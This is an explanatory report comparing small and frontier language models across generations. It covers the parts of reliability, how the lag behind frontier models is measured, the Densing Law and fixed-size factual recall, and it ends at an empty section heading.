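# Whether small language models have become as reliable as frontier models over successive generations

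## Small models, their generations, and the parts of reliability

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters and run in data centres. Small language models have a few billion and can run on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card, which makes them cheap to use and lets people keep private documents on their own machines.

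Small models also improve quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on one gaming graphics card match the best test scores of six to twelve months earlier. But a small model that matches a large one's score is not necessarily as reliable, because reliability has several parts and an ordinary test measures only one or two of them.

### Open weights and memory

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, and others keep them on their own servers. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models and supplies many of the measurements in this field, counts a model as open-weight in *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* if anyone can download the weights, which lets people host the model themselves and train it further. Nearly all the small models that researchers study are open-weight, because their sizes are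 public. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* notes that the parameter count of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is undisclosed. Closed "mini" and "nano" models may be small or only smaller than the developer's other models, so they need separate treatment.

Models with more parameters need more memory. Developers usually release each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 31 billion parameters takes up about 62 gigabytes. That fits on an 80-gigabyte data-centre card but not on an ordinary gaming card. Quantization reduces the memory needed by rounding each parameter to fewer bits, often about four. At four bits, a model with 9 billion parameters needs roughly 6 gigabytes and one with 4 billion needs roughly 3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026). *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's file list for a 30-billion-parameter model,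 includes a 16.8-gigabyte compressed version for a card with 24 gigabytes. Rounding can change some answers, so a test of the full weights is only indirect evidence about the compressed version someone runs on a laptop.

### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts and sends the token through only the few with the highest scores. The other experts are not used for that token, but they still have to be in memory because the router may send the next token to them.

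Such a model therefore has two sizes. The total parameter count includes every expert and determines how much memory the model needs. The active count includes only the parameters used for a given token and largely determines speed and cost. Alibaba puts both counts in the names of its Qwen models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active. The dense Qwen3.5-27B needs less memory but uses about nine times as many parameters for each token.

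Total parameter count is a more natural measure of size than active parameter count when comparing reliability, because an expert that is inactive for one question can still store facts needed to answer a later one. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters is therefore not comparable in reliability to a dense model with 3 billion parameters.

Even the total parameter count of the newest Qwen release depends on what is counted. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, "alongside additional n-gram embeddings". An n-gram is a short run of consecutive tokens. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, explains that when the model reads "New York City", it uses the last two tokens and the last three as keys to a large table. Each key leads to eight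 rows of 128 learned numbers, and the sixteen rows together give the model a vector of 2,048 numbers about the phrase. The table holds 20.5 billion parameters and can stay in main memory or on disk instead of on the graphics card. Adding the table and another 2 billion parameters for a module that drafts several tokens ahead to the original 35 billion gives a total close to the 57 billion on Qwen's download page.

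Kellogg sees this as a way to separate obscure knowledge from reasoning ability. If that is right, the number of facts a model can draw on will depend less on the size of the graphics card it runs on.

### Three size bands

"Small" has no agreed limit. Artificial Analysis uses the word for open-weight models of 4 to 40 billion parameters. Here it means a total of up to about 32 billion, roughly what one consumer graphics card can hold after quantization, and it covers three bands:

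- Up to 4 billion parameters. Compressed, these fit on a phone. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion according to MSPoweruser's *Phi-4-mini, Microsoft's new next-gen small model, has finally arrived*, sits near the top of the band.
- From 7 to 9 billion. This was the standard small size in 2023 and has the longest unbroken history, which makes it the best place to look for change over time.
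- From 12 to 32 billion. These need a good gaming card or a laptop with plenty of memory. Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, presented Google's 12-billion model as one for laptops.

A few models fall between the bands, such as Falcon3 10B from December 2024. Qwen4-35B-A3B lies just above the top band even without its table, but it still belongs here because its compressed version runs on a single consumer card, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

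### The generations since 2023

A generation is one numbered release of a model family, such as Qwen3 or Qwen3.5. The table pairs the main small releases with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available at the time, whatever its size. Most of the dates and sizes up to 2025 come from Epoch AI. The frontier models for early 2026 are the top-ranked ones in Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 led the 7 June 2026 ranking in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Stronger models came out that summer, so the pairing for August is approximate.

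| Date | Small release | Band | Frontier model of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 7–9B | GPT-4 |
| Autumn 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7–9B | GPT-4 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 7–9B | Claude 3 Opus |
| April 2024 | Phi-3-medium, 14B (Microsoft) | 12–32B | Claude 3 Opus |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 12–32B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 7–9B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
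| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 14B and 32B (Alibaba) | 12–32B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| December 2024 | Phi-4, 15B | 12–32B | o1 |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | 12–32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 14B and 32B | 12–32B | o3 |
| March 2026 | Qwen3.5 4B, 9B and 27B | all three | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Spring 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 12–32B | GPT-5.4 |
| June 2026 | Gemma 4 12B | 12–32B | Claude Opus 4.8 |
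| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta), Qwen3.8-27B | 12–32B | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| November 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini, 26B (Thinking Machines) | 12–32B | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 2026 | Olmicro, up to 2.7B (Ai2) | up to 4B | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | just above 32B | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Models in the same row can differ greatly in size. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, about 250 times the size of Mistral 7B. Alibaba's August 2026 flagship has 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active, compared with 27 billion for the small model from the same generation, according to 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026).

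The four main families have not kept the same pace. Qwen has steadily released new numbered generations. Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* still features Gemma 4. Microsoft has kept the Phi-4 number while adding variants such as the Phi-4-reasoning models, which it introduced a year after Phi-3. Meta moved from Llama to a new name with Muse Glimmer, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed as the company's return to open weights. Ai2 released Olmicro as a set of base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training in answering questions, so some tests of reliability hardly apply to them.

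Differences in how the models reason complicate comparisons between the table's rows. The 2023 models answered immediately, but many later ones have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Gemma 4 has one, unlike Gemma 3, and users of Qwen4-35B-A3B can choose among four levels of reasoning effort or turn it off. When a new generation does better than the last, part of the gain may come from the extra steps and part from better parameters.

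### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers, so people can use it to compare models from different developers and years. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index and, more recently, its Progress Index, which estimates one general ability from a model's results on all the company's tests.

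The percentage of questions a model answers correctly is a useful but incomplete measure of reliability. Wrong answers and blanks both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing, and random guessing on four-option questions earns a quarter of the marks on average. The score also doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently if the options had been in another order.

### Five parts of reliability

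*Recall* is the ability to state facts from a model's parameters alone, without a search or a supplied text. When asked who wrote the novel *The Radetzky March*, a model with good recall answers "Joseph Roth", while one with poor recall might give a plausible wrong answer such as "Stefan Zweig", another Austrian novelist of the period.

Now suppose a model is asked what Roth paid for a hotel room in Ostend in July 1936. Hardly any model will have that figure in its parameters, so the right response is "I don't know". *Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know, instead of guessing. Answering "Forty francs a night" would be a failure of abstention, however reasonable the price sounds.

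*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an output contains only what a text supplied by the user supports. For example, a user might supply a notice that reads "The archive opens at ten from Tuesday to Friday" and ask when to come. The answer "From ten, Tuesday to Friday" is faithful, but "From ten on weekdays" is not, because it adds Monday. "It closes at five" would also be unfaithful, even if true, because the notice gives no closing time.

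To measure *calibration*, the model must state its confidence in each answer. Asked whether the Danube or the Dnieper is longer, it might reply "the Danube, 90 per cent sure". That answer is correct, but a single answer cannot show whether the 90 per cent was justified. Across many answers given at 90 per cent, the model is well calibrated at that level if about nine in ten are right, and overconfident if only six in ten are.

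The remaining part is *prompt robustness*, which is how little a model's answers change when someone rewords or reformats a question without changing its meaning. For example, a model whose multiple-choice answers depend on the order of the options might correctly pick Mercury as the planet with the shortest year when Mercury is listed first, but pick Venus when Venus is first and Mercury is third.

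The word "hallucination" covers more than one of these kinds of failure. Some researchers use it for a false statement presented as fact, as with the forty francs, and others for a statement the supplied text does not support, as with the extra Monday. A low rate of one does not imply a low rate of the other.

A model can do well on one part of reliability and badly on another. Imagine two models, Ash and Birch, that each store 30 of 100 facts in their parameters. Asked about each fact, Ash answers every question and gets 30 right and 70 wrong. Birch answers 35, gets 30 right and 5 wrong, and declines the other 65. They have the same recall and would score the same on a benchmark that measures the percentage of questions answered correctly, but Ash gives its user fourteen times as many false statements. Ash would be well calibrated if it marked every answer "30 per cent sure", but that label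 would not help the user pick out the 30 correct answers.

The other parts of reliability can also vary separately. A model that names Stefan Zweig as the author of *The Radetzky March* however the question is phrased is robust but wrong, because Joseph Roth wrote it. Faithfulness can even conflict with recall. Roth's novel appeared in 1932, but if a supplied article gives 1934, a faithful summary repeats the error, and a model that silently corrects the date is being unfaithful to the article.

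### Three ways the gaps could behave

Small models catch up with earlier frontier models on ordinary benchmarks. The question is whether reliability gaps also close, stay fixed, or depend on how developers train the model.

The gaps between small and frontier models in reliability and in other skills might close together. Better data and longer training could improve a model generally, which would raise its reliability along with its scores in mathematics or programming.

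The limited number of parameters in a small model is also a reason to expect a fixed gap, at least in recall. Once a model has stored a method for adding fractions, it can use it on any number of problems, whereas a minor novelist's birthplace helps only with questions about that novelist. A small model cannot hold every such fact, and a later release of the same size faces much the same limit unless its developers store facts more compactly or move them elsewhere, as Qwen4's may have done with its table.

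Abstention looks more like a habit, which training could instil in a model of any size. Much would then depend on the training method, which varies between developers. According to Verdict, Meta began Muse Glimmer's training with distillation from its model Muse Spark, and ended with a mix of worked examples, more distillation and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, assigns to each possible next token. This passes on skill efficiently, but the small model may learn to answer as confidently as the teacher without learning the facts behind that confidence. Microsoft has put more emphasis on the choice of data. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B on about 200 billion tokens of text and images, a fifth of what comparable models used.

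To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to run the same test on several generations of models of similar size, and on frontier models released at the same times. Comparing one small model with one large one cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

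## How the lag behind frontier models is measured, and its size on ordinary benchmarks

Whether small models are catching up depends partly on how one measures the gap. If the best frontier model scores 80 on a benchmark and the best small model scores 65, the small model is 15 points behind. If frontier models first reached 65 ten months ago, it is also ten months behind. One gap can grow while the other shrinks, and neither measures how much models of a fixed size improve, which requires a third measure.

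### Three measures of distance

Let F(t) be the best score of any model available at date t, and S(t) the best score of any small model available at that date.

- The *same-date gap* is the difference in points: gap = F(t) − S(t).
- The *time lag* is the number of months since a frontier model first reached the small model's score: lag = t − u, where u is the earliest date at which F(u) was at least S(t).
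- The *time slope at fixed size* is the number of points a score rises per month of release date when the parameter count stays the same. Researchers estimate it by fitting an equation to many models of different sizes and dates: score = b₀ + b₁ log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ months. Here b₁ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in parameters adds, and b₂ is the time slope.

The gap in scores on a given date can grow even if the time lag stays constant. If small models always trail by ten months, the gap equals whatever the frontier gained in the last ten months. If the frontier rises one point a month, the gap is 10 points. If the frontier speeds up to two points a month, the gap reaches 20 points ten months later, though the lag is still ten months. If the frontier slows down, the gap narrows, even if the lag stays the same.

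A positive time slope means only that new small models beat old ones of the same size. To catch up, small models have to improve faster than frontier models, which gain from better training and often from more parameters. If the slope is zero, small models aren't improving, and their lag grows by a month every month.

| Measure | Small models catching up | Small models following at a constant lag | No progress at a fixed size |
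|---|---|---|---|
| Same-date gap | Usually falls | Steady only if the frontier's pace is steady | Grows while the frontier improves |
| Time lag | Falls | Constant | Grows by a month per month |
| Time slope | Usually above the frontier's monthly gain | Close to the frontier's monthly gain | Zero |

### What fits on a gaming card

The estimate of six to twelve months comes from an August 2025 study in which Epoch AI examined how good a model people could run on the best gaming graphics card then available. The researchers first worked out the largest model that would fit in the card's memory. Nvidia's RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes, can hold a 27-billion-parameter model at four bits, which needs about 15 gigabytes for its weights, 7 for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens and 2 for overhead. The newer RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes, can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters.

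They then looked for the strongest open-weight models within those limits and collected their scores on four measures. For each measure, they fitted one straight line to the leading small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines.

| Measure | What it consists of | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | 7.4 months |
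| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions testing knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of many benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Ratings from users who vote on models' answers | 12.4 months |

The composite index includes GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the three shorter lags are partly based on the same evidence. The lag on LM Arena, which is more independent, is much longer. Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than the lag on benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with that warning, although users' votes have their own biases.

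On LM Arena the small models also improved faster, by 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for frontier models. However, the size limit for small models rose from 28 to 40 billion parameters when the new graphics card came out, so the 125-point rate does not measure improvement at a fixed size, and some of it may come from larger cards. The average lags each cover the whole period, so they cannot show whether the lag shortened over time.

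### A worked example

Epoch AI's published scores for individual models on GPQA-Diamond give a rough idea of the change. Each row below pairs the best small model (up to 32 billion parameters) with the best frontier model at the time. The gaps and lags are calculated from the published scores and dates.

| Date | Small model | Score | Frontier model | Score | Same-date gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
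| October 2023 | Mistral 7B | 18 | Claude 2 | 35 | 17 | – |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 36 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 18 | 7.6 months |
| December 2024 | Phi-4, 15B | 57.5 | o1 | 75 | 17.5 | 3.0 months |
| March 2025 | EXAONE-Deep 32B (LG) | 66.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79 | 12.9 | 3.4 months |
| July 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 74 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 87 | 13 | 7.3 months |

The last lag is measured from December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 75. The gap is smaller in 2025 than before, but the lag shows no clear trend. The lag is also a jumpy measure because it depends on when particular frontier models were released. If EXAONE 4.0 had scored 76 instead of 74, its lag would be measured from o3-mini's release in January 2025 and would be 5.5 months. Phi-4's three-month lag is measured from o1-mini, a closed model of undisclosed size.

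The table also compares a 7-billion-parameter model at the start with a 32-billion-parameter model at the end. In July 2025, the best model near Mistral 7B's size was EXAONE-Deep 7.8B, which scored 62.6, more than three times Mistral's score but 24 points behind Grok 4. So the gap between models of about 8 billion parameters and frontier models of the same date grew from 17 to 24 points.

Mistral 7B's score is below the 25 per cent that random guessing would earn, so it has no meaningful lag, because a program that picked letters at random would have reached that score years earlier. Guessing also inflates the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. A standard correction subtracts the guessing rate and rescales the rest: (score − 25) / 75. The corrected scores are about 13 per cent for Claude 2, 65 for EXAONE 4.0 and 83 for Grok 4. If Mistral counts as zero, the gap between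 small and frontier models grew from 13 to 17 points after correction, but shrank from 17 to 13 in the raw scores.

The ratio of the small model's error rate to the frontier model's has grown, even though the difference in points has fallen. In 2023 Mistral got 82 per cent of the questions wrong and Claude 2 got 65 per cent wrong, so the small model made about 1.3 times as many errors. In July 2025 the error rates were 26 and 13 per cent, so the small model made twice as many. The ratio is often more useful for judging reliability, because someone who moves from the frontier model to the small one will have to find and correct twice as many mistakes.

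As scores approach 100, the gap in points between frontier and small models has to shrink. Grok 4 had only 13 points left to gain, so any further progress by small models would soon narrow the gap, even if frontier models were increasing their lead on harder questions. Epoch AI also tried an S-shaped curve, which accounts for the limits at 0 and 100, and found similar average lags. But no curve can measure a difference in ability on questions that the test does not contain.

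### The Densing Law

A steady lag behind a moving frontier requires small models to improve quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly. Their "capability density" compares a model's size with the size that a standard reference model would need for the same score:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A density of 3 means that a 9-billion-parameter model does as well as a reference model with 27 billion. Xiao and colleagues estimated the effective parameters in three steps:

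1. They trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss on the test answers, which is higher the less probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They then fitted the formula loss = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
2. Models this small score close to chance on most benchmarks, so the researchers used stronger existing models to link loss to scores. They fitted an S-shaped curve, score = c / (1 + e^(−γ(loss − l))) + d, which flattens out near the guessing rate and near the maximum.
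3. For each model under study, they ran the two formulas backwards, from score to loss and from loss to parameters, assuming that the reference model had trained on a trillion tokens.

The study measured the density of 29 open base models on five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B reached about 3. The highest density at each date followed the line ln(density) = At + B, with A about 0.0073 per day, so it doubled about every 95 days. A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 51 models up to April 2025 and put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density rises almost elevenfold in a year, so a 7-billion-parameter model should match a model of about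 75 billion parameters from a year earlier.

Xiao and colleagues attributed most of the increase in density to more and better training data. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The researchers also checked small models that developers had made from larger ones, by distillation or by removing parts, and only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its original.

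The law predicts how fast scores should rise over time for models of a fixed size. If ten times as many parameters add b₁ points, twice as many add b₁ × log₁₀(2), or about 0.3 b₁. Under the law, density doubles every 3.5 months, and each doubling should add the same amount as doubling the parameters, so the predicted monthly gain is b₂ = 0.3 b₁ / 3.5. In a worked case in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), b₁ is 14.9 points, so the law predicts a gain of about 1.3 points a month. The measured slope on that test, which covers stored facts, was close to zero.

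The doubling time could be too short for several reasons. The line follows the densest model at each date, so a typical release improves less evenly. The reference models are tiny, and the result depends on which ones Xiao and colleagues chose. They tested only base models because later training may include material similar to the benchmark questions. Developers increasingly add such material to the main training too, and the researchers acknowledged that this inflates some scores.

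Even if the Densing Law is accurate, it does not show that small models are catching up with frontier models, because frontier developers can use the same better data and methods and also add parameters.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The longest series of lag estimates covers open-weight models of any size, and most of the leading models are far too large to run on a gaming graphics card. Their lag is still a minimum for small open models, since the best small open model cannot be ahead of the best open model overall.

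Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. In October 2025 it found an average lag of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months when an open model counted as having caught up once its score was statistically indistinguishable from the closed model's, and six months when a strictly higher score was required. Epoch AI also changed its method between the two studies, from averaging over score levels to averaging over days, so the rise from 3.5 to four months may not reflect a real change, but the results give no evidence that the lag is shrinking.

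*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a similar result on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. On the day its weights became public, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the first closed model with the same score. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out in December 2026. The lag shows no steady trend.

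The online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. The size of the fall depends on the starting point. It is steep when measured from DeepSeek V3, but five months before that model, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure. Extrapolating from such a chart is risky. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted that open models would draw level on that day, but Raschka measured the lag on the same date and found that the best open model was 93 days behind.

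Models with similar lags can also differ in practical value. Raschka's lags for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 differ by only five weeks, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

### Public and private questions

Some benchmarks have public questions, and others keep theirs private so that developers cannot train on them. Open models do worse relative to closed models on the private ones, and Epoch AI cited this as a reason its four-month estimate may be too low. In a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

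The difference probably arises because developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. They may train on similar questions, or use the scores to choose among training methods. Rewriting familiar questions is one way to check for this. Part of the difference may have a less damaging explanation. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower an open model's score.

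Lags are also longer on narrower tests than on the general indexes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (October 2026) and about seven months on questions about assembling IKEA furniture (September 2026).

Tuning small models to public benchmarks affects the trend in the measured lag as well as its size. If developers do more of this tuning than they did in 2023, the lag on those benchmarks will shrink even if nothing changes for users.

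### Newer figures for small models

Epoch AI has not repeated its gaming-card study, but its later data can be used for a rough update. The scores must all come from the same edition of the index, because each new edition recalculates old results. The October 2025 edition scored o3 at about 144 and GPT-5 at 150. By May 2026, o3 was at 147 and GPT-5 was still at 150, so the gap had halved although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions, which is why Raschka used the Progress Index instead.

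In the May 2026 edition, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in February 2026, scores 144.9. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, released in February 2025) and o3 (147.3, released that April), so the small model was roughly ten to twelve months behind. The uncertainty range for its score, 141 to 151, includes the score of GPT-5, which came out less than seven months before the Qwen model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is slightly above the usual size limit for a small model.

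In the same edition, whether the same-date gap narrowed or widened depends on which older model is used for comparison. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was 11.7 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mistral 7B was 14.6 points behind GPT-4 in autumn 2023, which suggests that the gap narrowed. But 01.AI's Yi-34B, which is much closer to the Qwen model in total size, was only 8.6 points behind GPT-4 that November. That comparison suggests that the gap widened, although Yi-34B is dense and the Qwen model is not.

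Artificial Analysis' own ranking gives a somewhat shorter lag. It put open models under 32 billion parameters at the level of GPT-5 in spring 2026, seven to nine months after GPT-5 came out. The lag is much longer for models that run on a phone. In *Pocket Power*, an investor's blog post, Tunguz (2026) counted 23 months between GPT-4o and a phone-sized Gemma 4 model of the same level.

Closed small models have not gained on their larger counterparts either. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, GPT-5 nano was 9.1 points behind GPT-5 in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 nano was 9.9 points behind GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The difference for the mini versions grew from 4.4 to 7.4 points. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that both increases could be noise.

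## Recall of facts at a fixed model size

Small models' scores on science questions have risen quickly without an increase in size. If the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, a new 9-billion-parameter model should recall about as many facts as an old one of the same size, even if it reasons much better.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI tested factual recall in 201 models, including successive generations of most small-model families. Other research estimates that a model can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and Li proposes that this capacity limits recall at a fixed model size.

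### Fourteen hundred questions in seven tiers

Li needed questions that a model could not answer by reasoning alone, such as the year a university was founded. A model that knows roughly when universities were founded can narrow the answer to a range of perhaps 500 years, but picking the right year still takes about nine bits of information (2⁹ is 512), which the model must have stored.

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers maintain, and 345 are about computer scientists in bibliographic databases. Li wrote the remaining 97 or took them from earlier versions of the test. The databases were necessary because GPT-5 could not write obscure questions. About 82 per cent of its questions fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li asked for.

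Each question's tier depends on six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none answered correctly. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, which removed about 15 per cent of the candidates. The last two columns give the percentage scores of a recent small model and a frontier model.

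| Tier | Landmark model | Example question | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 98 | 100 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 68 | 99 |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | First year of the journal *Cancer* | 28 | 96 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1,000B | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 8 | 95 |
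| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Founding year of Universitas Imelda Medan | 5 | 67 |
| 7 | None | Country of the mountain Tadekho Hill | 6 | 20 |

The small model is nearly as good as the frontier model on common reference knowledge, but its score drops sharply on less widely known facts. Most of the gap is in the third, fourth and fifth tiers, which contain facts that have their own encyclopedia entries but that few people know by heart.

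Which facts a model stores depends on more than the fame of their subjects. On the Wikidata questions about the best-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages mention a famous bridge but few mention when it opened. Founding years of towns were harder than the towns' prominence would predict. Those of journals were easier, probably because bibliographies are full of journal names and dates.

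### Filtering and scoring

Li excluded questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, such as naming a chemical element from its number. Li also excluded researchers with very common names and researchers in machine learning, because models' training text contains so much about the latter. Wikidata questions had to include an identifying detail, since "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to several places. A check of the harder Wikidata questions led to 4 corrected answers, 64 rewordings and 51 replacements. In one case the database had credited a Giacometti sculpture to the foundry that cast it. A later automated check flagged another 89 questions, mostly because two people or places shared a name, and Li scored the models on the remaining 1,311.

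Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. For the computer scientists, a model has to name the person's field and one real paper, system, institution or colleague to earn the full point. The field alone earns half a point, because a model could get it right by guessing a popular field. The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven tier scores.

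### From size to score

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line gives a score of about 39 per cent for a model with 9 billion parameters and 72 per cent for one with 1,000 billion. Size alone accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. A straight line fits because scores on each tier rise over a different range of sizes. Scores on the first tier are almost at their maximum at 1 billion parameters, those on the fourth rise fastest, by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in size, and those on the seventh hardly rise.

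The fit is less precise for individual models. Li left each model out in turn, refitted the line and used the model's score to estimate its size. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the true size, but 14 per cent were off by a factor of more than three. The sample of 93 models also excludes some that refused an extreme number of questions or that later training had damaged.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67 per cent of the variation in recall, while active parameters explain only 41 per cent. This supports using total size when comparing recall.

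### Adding the release date

To find out whether newer models know more at the same size, Li fitted the equation for the time slope at fixed size to 100 open models with known release dates, from Mistral 7B in September 2023 to models from June 2026. Scores run from 0 to 1. Before Li added the dates, the effect of a tenfold increase in size, b₁, was 0.149, or about 15 points out of 100. The time slope, b₂, was +0.0013, or 0.13 points a month. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.0004 to +0.0033, so the data are consistent with no improvement. If the Densing Law applied to these facts, the slope would be +0.0129, ten times the estimate and far above the interval.

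The result barely changes when Li also controls for reasoning mode and mixture-of-experts designs, or leaves out two models distilled from a larger one. Leaving out the six models with under a billion parameters raises the slope to 0.20 points a month, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence against fast improvement is therefore much stronger than the evidence against slow improvement.

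Under the Densing Law, a new model should match one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier. At the measured slope, the gap would be about 35 months. At the top of the interval it would be about 14 months, still four times as long as under the law.

The test does show substantial progress when model size is measured by active parameters instead of total parameters. The slope rises to 0.84 points a month, about two-thirds of the Densing prediction. Newer models are more often mixtures of experts, which have few active parameters compared with their totals. Users who care mainly about speed therefore get more knowledge for the same computation than in 2023, but users limited by the memory of a graphics card do not benefit.

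### Reasoning tests and recall tests

Li ran the same analysis on developers' published scores for four well-known benchmarks. SimpleQA, from OpenAI, consists of short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. MMLU is the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro.

| Test | Open models | Time slope at fixed size, points per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +0.82 |
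| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 93 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | +0.03 |

This is the order we would expect if reasoning improves at a fixed size and recall does not. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, which requires the most reasoning, rise about 24 points a year. Gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which test both reasoning and knowledge, fall in between, though many models already score too high on MMLU to gain much more.

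The sizes of the slopes are less reliable than their order, because developers chose which scores to publish and tuning to public benchmarks inflates the slopes of the first three tests. SimpleQA matters most here because it is an independent test of recall, but its sample of ten models is very small, and developers publish SimpleQA scores mainly for their larger models. It therefore gives almost no separate evidence about models that fit on a phone or laptop.

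Phi-4 and Gemma 2 27B, both small models, differed far more in scientific reasoning than in recall of obscure facts. Phi-4 led by more than 20 points on GPQA-Diamond, but the two were almost level on Li's questions, at 43.2 and 42.8. Matching Gemma on recall was still a good result for Phi-4, because Gemma is nearly twice its size.

### How large the remaining gap is

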